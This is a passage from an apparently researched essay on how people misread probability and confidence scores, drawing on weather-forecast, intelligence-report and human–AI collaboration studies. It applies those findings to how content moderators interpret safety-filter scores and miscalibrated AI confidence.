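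About two-thirds of the New Yorkers correctly took a 30% chance of rain to mean that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. A quarter thought it would rain for 30% of the day, and a few thought it would rain in 30% of the region. In the European cities, only a fifth to a third chose the correct answer, and the most popular answer was that it would rain for 30% of the day. Europeans were also more likely to name the correct answer as the worst than either of the others. People who hold either wrong interpretation expect that it will certainly rain, for part of the day or in part of the region.

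Most people understood the percentage in a forecast of a 30% chance of rain, and many correctly restated it as 3 in 10 or as odds of 7 to 3 against rain. They misunderstood what the percentage referred to, which the forecast didn't specify. Several people in New York and Berlin thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe a psychiatrist who told patients that an antidepressant carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients expected problems in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

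A safety score shown without an explanation also leaves users to guess what it refers to. A moderator could take a harassment score of 0.3 to mean that 30% of the message is harassing, or that three in ten reviewers would object to it. The second reading resembles the mistake of thinking that a 30% chance of rain means three in ten meteorologists expect rain, but it is roughly right for Perspective's toxicity score.

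People learned little about what rain probabilities mean from years of seeing them in forecasts. Those who had seen them for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to interpret the percentage as a share of days (a correlation of 0.2). German newspapers rarely explained the figure, and the Dutch weather institute's website described a 30–70% chance both as "possible" and as rain "in some places". Moderators who see thousands of confidence scores may likewise never learn what the scores mean if nobody explains them.

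The shares depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig (2020), in *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, put a similar question to a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany. 23% answered correctly and 47% chose area, which leaves about 30% for duration. But in a 1980 study in Oregon, which Gigerenzer and colleagues set out to extend, only 3% chose area and 3% chose duration. That study mostly surveyed students and offered two longer, more carefully worded alternatives. We therefore can't use the weather figures to predict what share of moderators will misread a score.

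Expertise helps, though not completely. Of 144 experts at the German weather service, 77% gave the right answer and 21% chose area.

Misunderstanding what a probability refers to doesn't always change what people do. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be for them to take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 56% among those who correctly took a chance of rain to mean a share of days, 54% among those who thought it meant a share of the time, and 51% among those who thought it meant a share of the region. The mistake could matter more in content moderation. A moderator who thinks a score of 30% means that 30% of a message is harassing will believe that the message certainly contains harassment, and may delete it even though the score means a violation is unlikely.

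Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend adding a sentence to the forecast that explains what the percentage does and doesn't count. They did not test this. Some Italian websites had already published such explanations with little visible effect on the answers in Milan, but few people may have read them, so this is weak evidence against putting the explanation in the forecast itself.

### Uncertainty read as a definite quantity

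People who read a chance of rain as the share of the time or area that will get rain are making what *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) calls the deterministic construal error. They don't notice that a display expresses uncertainty and take it to show a single definite quantity, such as an amount of rain or a wind speed.

The error turned up by accident in a test of temperature forecasts. Each forecast showed the most likely temperature in the middle of a bracket, and the ends of the bracket marked the range that had an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature. Although a prominent key explained every number, 36% of participants read the top of the bracket as the daytime high and the bottom as the night-time low, the two temperatures that many weather websites show.

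The researchers then tried to prevent the mistake by changing the design. They replaced solid lines with broken ones, blurred the ends, turned the bracket around, moved the key inside the forecast, and added a separate line to show the real change between day and night. Participants kept making the error. Some made it even when the forecast gave one temperature followed by a plus-or-minus figure, which meant they had to add or subtract to get the wrong answer. When the researchers replaced the picture with words and numbers, 94% of participants identified the right temperatures.

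Joslyn and Savelli suggest that people substitute an easier question for a harder one, because a single outcome takes less effort to think about than several outcomes with different chances. Readers do this before noticing that there is another interpretation, and they are more likely to do it if similar displays have usually shown definite quantities. Joslyn and Savelli add that most studies can't detect when people read the display as a definite quantity, because the questions reveal that it is about uncertainty.

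Professionals also misread maps of probability as maps of the weather itself. In one study, a third of weather forecasters shown a map of the chance of rain took deeper colours to mean heavier rain. In another, almost half of expert users from fields such as emergency management and agriculture thought the grey areas on a map meant normal temperatures, when grey marked the probability of near-normal temperatures.

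Joslyn and Savelli suspect that people would make the same error outside weather forecasting, but their examples don't test this. Safety filters seem likely to invite it. A bar that is 92% full beside a message looks like a gauge, and users could easily assume it measures the amount of abuse in the message. The developer who asked whether a higher score for sexual content meant a more explicit picture had made this mistake from a number alone. So the success of the written forecast, which explained its numbers in a sentence, doesn't show that printing "0.92" by itself is safe.

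People can nevertheless use probabilities they would struggle to define. Joslyn and Savelli cite an experiment in which farmers in Zimbabwe, with little or no formal education in mathematics, chose crops for wet or dry years. A spinning wheel showed the probability of each kind of year, and the farmers' choices improved over the course of the experiment. In other experiments, forecasts with numerical probabilities improved decisions and trust as much among people with a high-school education or less as among college graduates. These findings are a good reason to show people probabilities, although the farmers had no doubt about what the wheel represented.

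### Likelihood mistaken for severity

*Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, 2022) directly tested whether people confuse how likely an event is with how bad it would be. The researchers asked 489 students to imagine 40 approaching storms, each with seven forecasts of the chance that a tornado would hit their home. The students were told that every storm would produce winds of 90–112 miles per hour, so their severity ratings should have stayed the same.

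Each student saw one of five kinds of forecast. After each forecast, the students marked the likelihood and the severity of a tornado on two separate lines. The table shows how far their likelihood ratings exceeded the true probability when that was between 25% and 40%, and how closely their two ratings rose and fell together:

| Forecast | Overestimate of likelihood | Correlation between likelihood and severity ratings |
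|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 42 points | 0.79 |
| "Watch" or "warning" | 34 points | 0.69 |
| Colour and a percentage range | 34 points | 0.68 |
| Percentage range | 25 points | 0.56 |
| Single percentage | 18 points | 0.58 |

Colour caused the most confusion, and adding numbers to it only partly helped. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions* (2024) also found, in two experiments, that probabilities improved people's understanding of how likely a tornado was but that colour-coding led to several misunderstandings. Joslyn and Savelli cite a study of the former US terrorism alert scale in which 58% of participants put the colours in a different order from the one the government intended.

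Plain percentages did better, but students who saw only a percentage still rated likelier tornadoes as more severe and overestimated probabilities they had just read. Some of the overestimate may come from students marking a line instead of writing a number. Of all the weather research, this experiment comes closest to the moderator's situation, because a safety score also expresses likelihood and people also want to know about severity. Messages differ in severity, so a moderator who confuses likelihood with severity may often be right by chance and never discover the mistake. The participants were students who mostly lived where tornadoes are rare, so the effect sizes may not carry over to trained staff.

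### Base rates and counts

Suppose 1% of messages are unsafe, and a filter flags 80% of unsafe messages and 9.3% of safe ones. The chance that a flagged message is unsafe is then 8%, but a moderator given these figures might be tempted to estimate it at close to 80%. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, because the person ignores how rare unsafe messages are.

The same facts are easier to follow as counts. Out of 1,000 messages, 10 are unsafe. The filter flags 8 of those and 92 of the 990 safe ones, so 8 of the 100 flagged messages are unsafe. Counts like these, made by dividing one population into groups, are called natural frequencies. They already include the base rate, so the reader needs only the number of flagged messages and how many of those are unsafe.

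Frequencies lose this benefit when they are counted from separate groups. With "80 of every 100 unsafe messages and 93 of every 1,000 safe ones", the reader has to factor in the base rate, and the calculation is as hard as with percentages.

Psychologists have repeatedly found, mostly with problems about medical tests, that more people get the right answer with natural frequencies than with percentages, although many still get it wrong. Pictures can help further. In studies that Joslyn and Savelli cite, icon arrays (grids of small symbols that each stand for one person) communicated such risks more effectively, especially to people less comfortable with numbers. But they also cite evidence that adding information to a written problem can work about as well, so the benefit may come from making the groups clear rather than from the picture itself.

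This research applies only partly to safety filters. In most of the experiments, people had to work out an answer from several figures. A moderator shouldn't have to, because the company can do the calculation and display the result. "8 of 100 flagged messages are unsafe" is then better than "8%" simply because it makes clear what the number counts. Both figures go out of date when the base rate changes.

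Leaving out the number doesn't solve the problem either. Fleischhut and colleagues asked people about a forecast, given without a probability, of a local thunderstorm on a summer afternoon, issued a day ahead. In Germany, about eight in ten of these forecasts are false alarms. The median guess was four in ten among the public and five in ten among the weather service's own experts. Moderators have to make the same kind of guess when a filter flags messages without showing a score, and they may well greatly overestimate how many flags are correct.

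### Words and numbers

Many systems replace a score with a word such as "likely" or "high". This avoids the look of false precision, but people interpret these words differently. Joslyn and Savelli report that people in one study gave "likely" values ranging from 0.5 to 0.99. In another study, answers for "possible" clustered around two values, 0.05 and 0.55.

One remedy is to publish official definitions. The US intelligence community's standard defines "likely" as 55–80% and "very unlikely" as 5–20%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether such definitions work. They showed 924 members of the public sentences from intelligence reports and asked for a best estimate and the range of numbers the writers had in mind. Some people saw only the words. Others could open a table of definitions, hover over the word to see its definition, or read the definition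 in brackets beside the word.

| Where the definition appeared | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a linked table | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets beside the word | 66% | 82% |

The main weakness of the table and the pop-up was that many people didn't use them. Only 47% opened the table, and 46% reported using the pop-up, although the instructions had pointed it out. The overlap was somewhat higher among people who used them, at 44% for the table and 49% for the pop-up, but still well below the result for brackets.

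This finding should carry over well to moderation screens, because whether people look up a definition has little to do with the subject of the reports. If a company explains "high" in a help page, many moderators will probably never see the explanation. Moderators who use the same labels every day might learn them better than people in a single online survey. But Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who learn fixed numbers for such phrases and still convert them differently when the context changes.

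People disagree more about what negative probability words mean than positive ones. In the same experiment, best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely". Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) argue that negative phrases also undermine communication in climate science.

Researchers who study AI don't agree on what counts as "high" confidence either. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) note in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that one earlier study treated 75% confidence as high and another treated it as medium. The second study found that people tended to trust a model when its confidence was above 80% and to be sceptical when it was below 60%, which puts 75% in between. A sensible threshold for "high" depends on the task. A confidence of 75% is high for a puzzle with five possible answers, where a random guess is right 20% of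 the time, but low for a decision to close someone's account.

Fregosi and colleagues concluded that people may interpret the same percentage differently, so they used the labels "high", "medium" and "low" in their experiment on how people respond to AI advice. Labels are quick to read, but someone has to choose where "high" begins, and a reader who sees only the label can't tell whether they would have chosen differently. For example, a reader who sees only Google's label "negligible" can't tell that the score was 0.23. Wintle's results suggest that it is better to print the label and the number together.

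### Do decimals make a score look more exact?

Intelligence analysts have long worried that readers will think their numbers were scientifically calculated or measured. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian unit that added figures to its reports between 2004 and 2011, calling a war "very unlikely (1/10)", for example. Staff at first resisted the numbers for this reason, especially percentages. They later got used to them, and the numbers drew more attention to the analysts' judgements and made the uncertainty clearer. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, point out that people often defend vague language by arguing that precise probabilities could bias decision makers, but that researchers had rarely tested this rigorously.

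The mistake is more understandable for readers of a safety score, because a computer did calculate the 0.92. It seems plausible that readers would trust 0.9173 even more, and "about 90%" less. But the experiments on weather and intelligence reports compared words, colours, ranges and whole percentages, so they don't show whether extra decimals have this effect or how large it is.

How many decimals a company can justify is easier to establish. Suppose that 92% of messages with a certain score really are unsafe. To confirm that figure to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check about 11,300 of those messages:

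n = 0.92 × 0.08 × (1.96 / 0.005)² ≈ 11,300

Confirming 0.9173 to its last digit would take about 117 million checked messages. A company that has checked 200 knows the rate only to within several percentage points, so even two decimal places, as in 0.92, are more precise than its data supports.

Showing people a range instead of a single figure doesn't seem to confuse them much. In the tornado experiment, students who saw a range of percentages didn't estimate likelihood significantly worse overall than those who saw a single figure. The storms changed quickly and the students had to process seven forecasts for each one, so this result is encouraging for moderators who work quickly. Gulacsik and colleagues also cite evidence that people sometimes find ranges more credible.

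### What language models know and what users think they know

Chatbots usually don't show a confidence score, so users have to judge whether an answer is right from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information is lost this way.

The researchers first extracted the models' confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D. For short trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". Guard models produce their scores in much the same way. The researchers then had the model write an explanation of its answer and showed this to people, who estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Each person saw 40 questions and never saw the model's confidence.

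People's estimates were much less well calibrated than the models' own confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people thought the models were right more often than they were. The researchers call this difference the calibration gap. They also found a discrimination gap. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

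| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but hardly any of it reached the users, partly because most participants knew little about the subjects. When participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves with a model's help, they agreed with it 82% of the time.

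The size of the overestimate may not be typical. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. People who had an accurate impression of how chatbots usually perform, and expected the same here, would still have overestimated accuracy on this set. This affects the calibration gap more than the discrimination gap, which doesn't depend on the overall share of correct answers.

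A second experiment changed the explanations so that they began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure" and came in three lengths. People's confidence followed these phrases closely. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34.

The phrases in this experiment didn't depend on the model's actual confidence. To estimate what would happen if they did, the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, and both gaps narrowed. This result is a simulation, because no participant used a system whose phrases were reliable throughout. People might respond more strongly once they had learned that "I am not sure" reflected low confidence.

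These findings come from AI systems, so they apply more directly than the weather studies, but they concern sentences rather than displayed scores. They are most relevant to guard models that explain their verdicts. A moderator who reads several paragraphs about why a message is dangerous may become more confident in the verdict just because the explanation is long. However, the participants were members of the public answering general questions, and a moderator who knows the policy well has more basis for disagreeing with the model.

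Better communication also can't supply information that the model's confidence lacks. If users had known GPT-3.5's confidence exactly and relied on it alone, they would still have ranked a wrong answer above a right one about a quarter of the time. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that newer models, too, can be well calibrated and still have confidence scores that poorly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

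In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people judged more accurately whether the model was right when the phrases matched its confidence, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Someone who recognises that an answer is probably wrong gains little from this if they don't know the right one.

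## What do people do when a score is miscalibrated, and can they learn to correct for it?

People usually take a displayed score at face value, so they accept more wrong advice when scores are too high and reject more correct advice when scores are too low. Researchers call these errors misuse and disuse, respectively. People can learn to correct for distorted scores, sometimes within 50 decisions, if they find out each time whether the model was right. People who oversee safety filters rarely get that feedback.

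### A well-calibrated score that didn't improve decisions

Even an accurate score helps only if people can use it well. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, made a prediction, and then chose whether to keep it or use a model's prediction instead. Half the participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, and the researchers had checked that these figures matched its actual accuracy.

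The scores changed how much people trusted the model. Participants who saw no scores chose the model's prediction about equally often whether the model was confident or not. Those who saw scores chose it significantly more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it slightly less often when confidence was below 60%. This was true even of participants who had to decide without seeing the prediction.

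The participants' final answers were no more accurate, however. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75% of the time. The model did better at every level of confidence, so someone who knows only its score should always follow it, and the score can't improve the decision. For example, if the model is right 55% of the time where it is least confident and a participant 52%, rejecting its advice there makes the answers slightly less accurate. Where the model was very confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few answers.

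The experiment had only nine people in each of eight conditions, so it could have missed a modest gain. In a follow-up, nine more people saw how much each fact had contributed to the model's prediction, but this didn't help them tell when to trust it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could describe more explicitly where a model tends to make mistakes, although they did not test this. A moderator might find the warning "this filter often mistakes song lyrics for threats" more useful than a score of 0.6, because the warning shows which messages the moderator can probably judge better than the filter.

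### Scores that are ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when the scores are wrong. They asked 126 people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer with a percentage and a coloured bar showing its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for the second and 80% for the third.

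Participants first practised on ten photos without learning the right answers. The researchers then asked whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one answered correctly, less than the third expected from guessing. Most thought the AI was well calibrated. They had little chance of noticing otherwise, because they could compare its answers only with their own. Even with the right answers, ten photos are too few to reveal a ten-point gap between its confidence and its accuracy, since an AI that is right 70% of the time will often get six or eight out of ten by luck.

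Participants then identified 30 more photos, again without feedback. In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers explained the AI's calibration before the practice photos. The table shows the results for the final 30 photos in both experiments. Misuse is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people switched to, and disuse is the share of its right answers that they did not switch to.

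| AI's average confidence | Calibration explained? | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

The disuse figures look alarming partly because they seem to include photos on which people already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. Counting photos makes the effect clearer. The AI was right about 21 of the 30. In the first experiment, people with the well-calibrated AI switched to a right answer on about 5.7 photos and to a wrong one on about 2.5. People with the underconfident AI switched to a right answer on only 3.5. Those with the overconfident AI switched to a wrong answer on 3.7, and to a right answer no more often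 than people with the well-calibrated AI.

People without help got about 65% of such photos right. With the well-calibrated AI they must have reached about 77%, better than the AI's own 70%. So on this task, unlike the income task, people could contribute something the AI lacked, and a well-calibrated score helped them do it. Miscalibration reduced the gain from 12 points to about 7. No group received advice without a score, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding a miscalibrated score would be better than displaying it.

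"Well calibrated" here means only that the AI's average confidence equalled its overall accuracy, the weakest test Dawid describes. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around the average. The results therefore apply to scores that are too high or too low overall. A filter that is right on average but overconfident about sarcasm, for example, could affect people differently.

### Telling people that the scores are wrong

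In the second experiment, participants read an explanation such as "the AI you will collaborate with is overconfident", with an example, and had to tick a box to confirm they understood. After each practice photo they learned whether they were right, and they were also told how accurate they and the AI had been overall. Of those with an underconfident AI, 76% then correctly identified the miscalibration, as did 74% of those with an overconfident one.

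Knowing about the problem didn't significantly improve their decisions. People with the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong answers than the corresponding group in the first experiment, but also fewer right ones. Their trust in the AI's predictions was 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, although the predictions were just as accurate.

The reaction to the underconfident AI is harder to justify. The explanation should have raised people's trust in its answers, since an underconfident AI is right more often than its scores indicate. Instead, trust was 4.4, compared with 5.0 in the first experiment. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, seeing too much confidence as arrogance and too little as a lack of skill.

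The researchers' wording may have contributed to the distrust of the overconfident AI. Their example described an AI that was 90% confident but right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. A participant who subtracted 20 points from a score of 80% would have expected the AI to be right 60% of the time, which is worse than most people did alone. The wording can't explain how the group with the underconfident AI reacted, because adding 20 points to that AI's scores would have made people trust it too much.

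The evidence on warnings has other limits. Participants received the explanation and the feedback together, so we can't separate their effects, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments. A more specific message might work better, such as "when this AI shows 80%, it is right about 70% of the time", but a company that knows this can display 70% instead. Li and colleagues also consider better calibration the fundamental solution.

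A similar trade-off appears with advice from language models. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a 2024 experiment, participants answered a question, saw a model's advice and answered again. Some also saw one of three interventions meant to help them decide when to rely on the advice. The interventions could significantly reduce reliance on wrong advice, but they generally reduced useful reliance too. Participants also reported a larger increase in confidence when they had made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the model.

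A warning can therefore make people more cautious without helping them judge when to be cautious. With a safety filter, they might wrongly delete less content but miss more threats.

### What the experiment with logic puzzles shows

Fregosi and colleagues reported a much larger difference between the effects of calibrated and miscalibrated confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the researchers classed the AI's confidence as calibrated, and by only 2 points where they classed it as miscalibrated.

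These figures depend on an unusual definition of calibration. The researchers called a single answer calibrated if it was right and had high confidence, or wrong and had low confidence. Calibration is usually a property of a set of answers. If an AI gives ten answers with 90% confidence and nine are right, it is perfectly calibrated on that set, but the researchers' definition would class the wrong answer as miscalibrated. Their definition is closer to discrimination, which is the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. People can apply it to an answer only after they know whether that answer is right.

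All the participants also used the same AI, so the experiment compares two sets of its answers rather than two AIs. Its confidence was calibrated in the researchers' sense on eight puzzles, miscalibrated on seven and medium on five. The high and low labels were therefore right on 8 of 15 puzzles, barely better than chance. Nobody worked with a well-calibrated system, so the experiment doesn't measure how much one would help. Everyone also saw the puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the difference could be due to easier puzzles in one set.

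The experiment does show how strongly people respond to the labels. The table gives the ratio of harmful to helpful responses for each kind of answer. A response was harmful if someone kept a wrong first answer when the AI was right, or abandoned a right one when the AI was wrong. A ratio above 1 means harmful responses were more common than helpful ones.

| AI's answer | Confidence label | Researchers' term | Harmful responses relative to helpful ones |
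|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | Calibrated | 0.54 |
| Right | Low | Miscalibrated | 6.29 |
| Wrong | High | Miscalibrated | 0.46 |
| Wrong | Low | Calibrated | 0.14 |

Low confidence labels did the most harm here. When the AI was right but labeled "low" confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it. When the AI was wrong, a "high" label made people more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, but most still kept the right one. Few people started with a right answer, though, because the puzzles were hard to solve alone. People in a pilot study solved only about 26% of them without help, and random guessing would solve 20%.

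Participants rated the AI's advice as more useful when its confidence was high than when it was low (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). They also rated it as slightly more useful when its confidence matched its correctness (2.21 against 2.09), which Fregosi and colleagues take as a sign that people can sense when confidence is unwarranted. But this second gap was only a fifth as large, so people seem to have cared much more about whether the advice was confident than about whether the confidence was justified.

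### Learning from feedback

The people in the income experiment got feedback on every prediction, but their model's scores were already accurate, so they had nothing to correct. Those in the photo experiments got feedback on ten practice photos at most. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people feedback after each of 50 decisions. Participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, learned immediately whether their judgement was correct, and earned a cent for each correct one.

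The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so watching them didn't help. The AI was right half the time, so always accepting or always rejecting its answer would also have given a score of about 50%. Participants could do better only by learning how its confidence related to its accuracy.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the AI. The second and third columns below show the median confidence for right and wrong answers, before rounding. The last two show how often people judged the AI correctly at the start and at the end.

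| Version of the AI | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to use the overconfident and underconfident versions as well as the standard one. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% in the last ten trials, while their acceptance of its right answers rose to 92%. So feedback, unlike the warnings, reduced misuse without increasing disuse.

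### How people adjust a score in their heads

Li and Steyvers built a mathematical model of this learning. It assumes that a person who sees a confidence c turns it into a personal estimate v of the chance that the AI is right:

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

The number b is the person's baseline trust, which raises or lowers their estimate regardless of the AI's confidence. The number w is their sensitivity to the score. If w is 0, they ignore the score, and if w is negative, they trust the AI less when its confidence is higher. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value.

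At the start, the average participant had a b of 0.60 and a w of 0.69. A confidence of 50% has log-odds of 0, so the participant's estimate was 1 / (1 + e^(−0.60)), or 65%. With the same b and w, a confidence of 90% became 89%, and 10% became 29%. People therefore started out trusting low-scoring answers too much.

After each trial, the person compares the estimate with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference changes both numbers:

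new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × log[c / (1 − c)]

The learning rates α and β control the size of each change, and an outcome the person fully expected changes nothing. This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists have long used to describe how people and animals learn from surprises.

Suppose a typical participant sees the overconfident AI give a wrong answer with 90% confidence. The participant's estimate was 0.89, so the error is −0.89. In this condition the average learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. The new b is 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19, and the new w is 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.59. The next time the AI gives an answer with 90% confidence, the participant will estimate 82% instead of 89%. The estimate for 50% confidence falls further, from 65% to 55%.

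By the last trial, b had fallen to about −1.9 for people with the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 for those with the underconfident one. In every condition except the reversed one, w had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9, so people were relying much more on differences between scores.

The learning rates depended on which outcomes were surprising. People with the overconfident AI lowered their baseline trust faster when it was wrong than they raised it when it was right. The pattern reversed with the underconfident AI. The mathematical model matched 75% of individual decisions, which is good for such a simple rule but doesn't prove that people think this way.

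The first equation has the same form as Platt scaling applied to a model's logits. A developer who recalibrates a filter chooses b and w to fit a set of labelled cases, while the participants moved toward suitable values one case at a time. The correction for a new base rate, described earlier, changes only b.

### Why the task was easier than real oversight

The AI's scores in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. In the standard condition, the researchers drew the scores' logits from two bell curves, centred on 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For a score with logit x, the log-odds that the answer was right are

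[(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / (2 × 0.5²) = 8x

A score of 60% has a logit of 0.405, so answers with that score were right about 96% of the time. The "standard" AI was therefore far from calibrated in the usual sense. Participants only had to find a cut-off and accept everything above it, without learning an accurate probability for each score. Someone who knew the best cut-off would have been correct 97% of the time.

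Real scores are much less informative than the ones in this experiment, where a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one more than 99% of the time, before rounding. For GPT-3.5's confidence in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the figure was 75%. When scores overlap that much, a single wrong answer is weak evidence of whether the scale is distorted, so people would probably need many more than 50 cases to learn the same lesson.

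Feedback is also slower and less complete in most real oversight, and Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder without immediate feedback. A moderator who deletes a harmless message may find out only if the sender appeals weeks later. If the filter lets a harmful message through and nobody reports it, the moderator never finds out.

Checking only flagged messages can also make it hard to tell whether scores are merely too high or completely uninformative. Suppose a moderator sees only messages with scores of about 0.9 and finds that half of them break the rules. The log-odds of 0.9 are 2.2 and those of 50% are 0, so any values with b + 2.2w = 0 fit these results. If b is −2.2 and w is 1, the filter's scores are all too high but still informative, and a score of 0.99 means a 92% chance of a violation. If b and w are both 0, the scores are uninformative, and the chance at 0.99 is still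 50%. To tell these cases apart, the moderator has to check messages with other scores.

Random checks solve that problem but require more work. If 1% of messages are harmful, there is about a 60% chance that a random sample of 50 contains no harmful messages. By contrast, the participants in the experiment saw about 25 right answers and 25 wrong ones. A company can make its checks more informative by sampling messages from every range of scores, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it estimates how common violations are.

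A new version of the filter may also score the same messages differently, as OpenAI's new moderation model did, and a moderator used to the old scores would have to learn the new ones.

Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can recalibrate scores themselves, designers may be able to tolerate more miscalibration. Relying on users in this way seems a poor choice for most safety filters. The company could use the same labelled cases that one moderator would need to learn from to correct the scores for everyone, including new staff and any software that acts on the scores automatically.

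### When high scores mean low accuracy

The reversed AI was much harder to learn. People began by accepting more of its wrong answers (68%) than its right ones (51%), because they assumed that higher confidence meant higher accuracy. By the end they accepted 35% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. But 44% of them failed to learn the reversed scale, which by the researchers' definition meant they correctly judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers. In each of the other conditions, fewer than 15% failed to learn.

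The 44% may slightly understate the problem. Someone guessing at random has about a 13% chance of getting at least 13 out of 20 right, so a few of the apparent learners may just have been lucky.

Most of those who failed ended up ignoring the scores rather than trusting high ones. Their sensitivity to the scores, w, averaged 0.01 at the end, compared with −2.15 for successful learners. The two groups began with similar assumptions, but the successful learners changed their sensitivity far more after each surprise. After a wrong answer, their learning rate for w was 0.50, compared with 0.015 for the others.

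A working filter is unlikely to have a completely reversed scale, but a display can easily create one. For example, a moderator might switch from a tool that scores how likely a message is to be unsafe to one that scores how likely it is to be safe. A scale can also be reversed for only some cases. On the hard pairs in RM-Bench, one reward model scored the worse response higher more than half the time. Moderators would find it even harder to learn to correct for a partial reversal, because they would first have to notice which cases were different. A clear label or a change to the software is a much safer remedy than relying on moderators to learn from experience.

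### People's confidence in themselves

Whether someone accepts advice depends on both the model's score and their confidence in their own judgement. According to research summarised by Cau and Spano (2025), overconfident people may dismiss useful advice when they are mistaken, and underconfident people often seek advice even when they are right.

Suppose a moderator judges a certain kind of message correctly 70% of the time but feels 90% sure, and the filter gives its verdict with a calibrated confidence of 80%. If they disagree and the moderator goes with whichever verdict has the higher confidence, the moderator will overrule the filter. Recalibrating the filter wouldn't help, because its score is already correct. This is one reason a company that improves its filter's calibration may see little change in its moderators' decisions.

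The model's score can also change how confident people feel. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's confidence. This is a problem when people work with AI systems, because a person's confidence should reflect that person's own accuracy. If a moderator becomes surer of a first impression merely because the filter gave a high score, the moderator's confidence is no longer separate evidence. Recording the moderator's confidence before displaying the score would at least preserve the original judgement.

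Delegating more of the work to an AI may also make people worse at judging their own performance. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* examined people who made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of AI help in remembering and judging information. As the title indicates, using the AI this way made people's confidence a less accurate guide to how well they performed.

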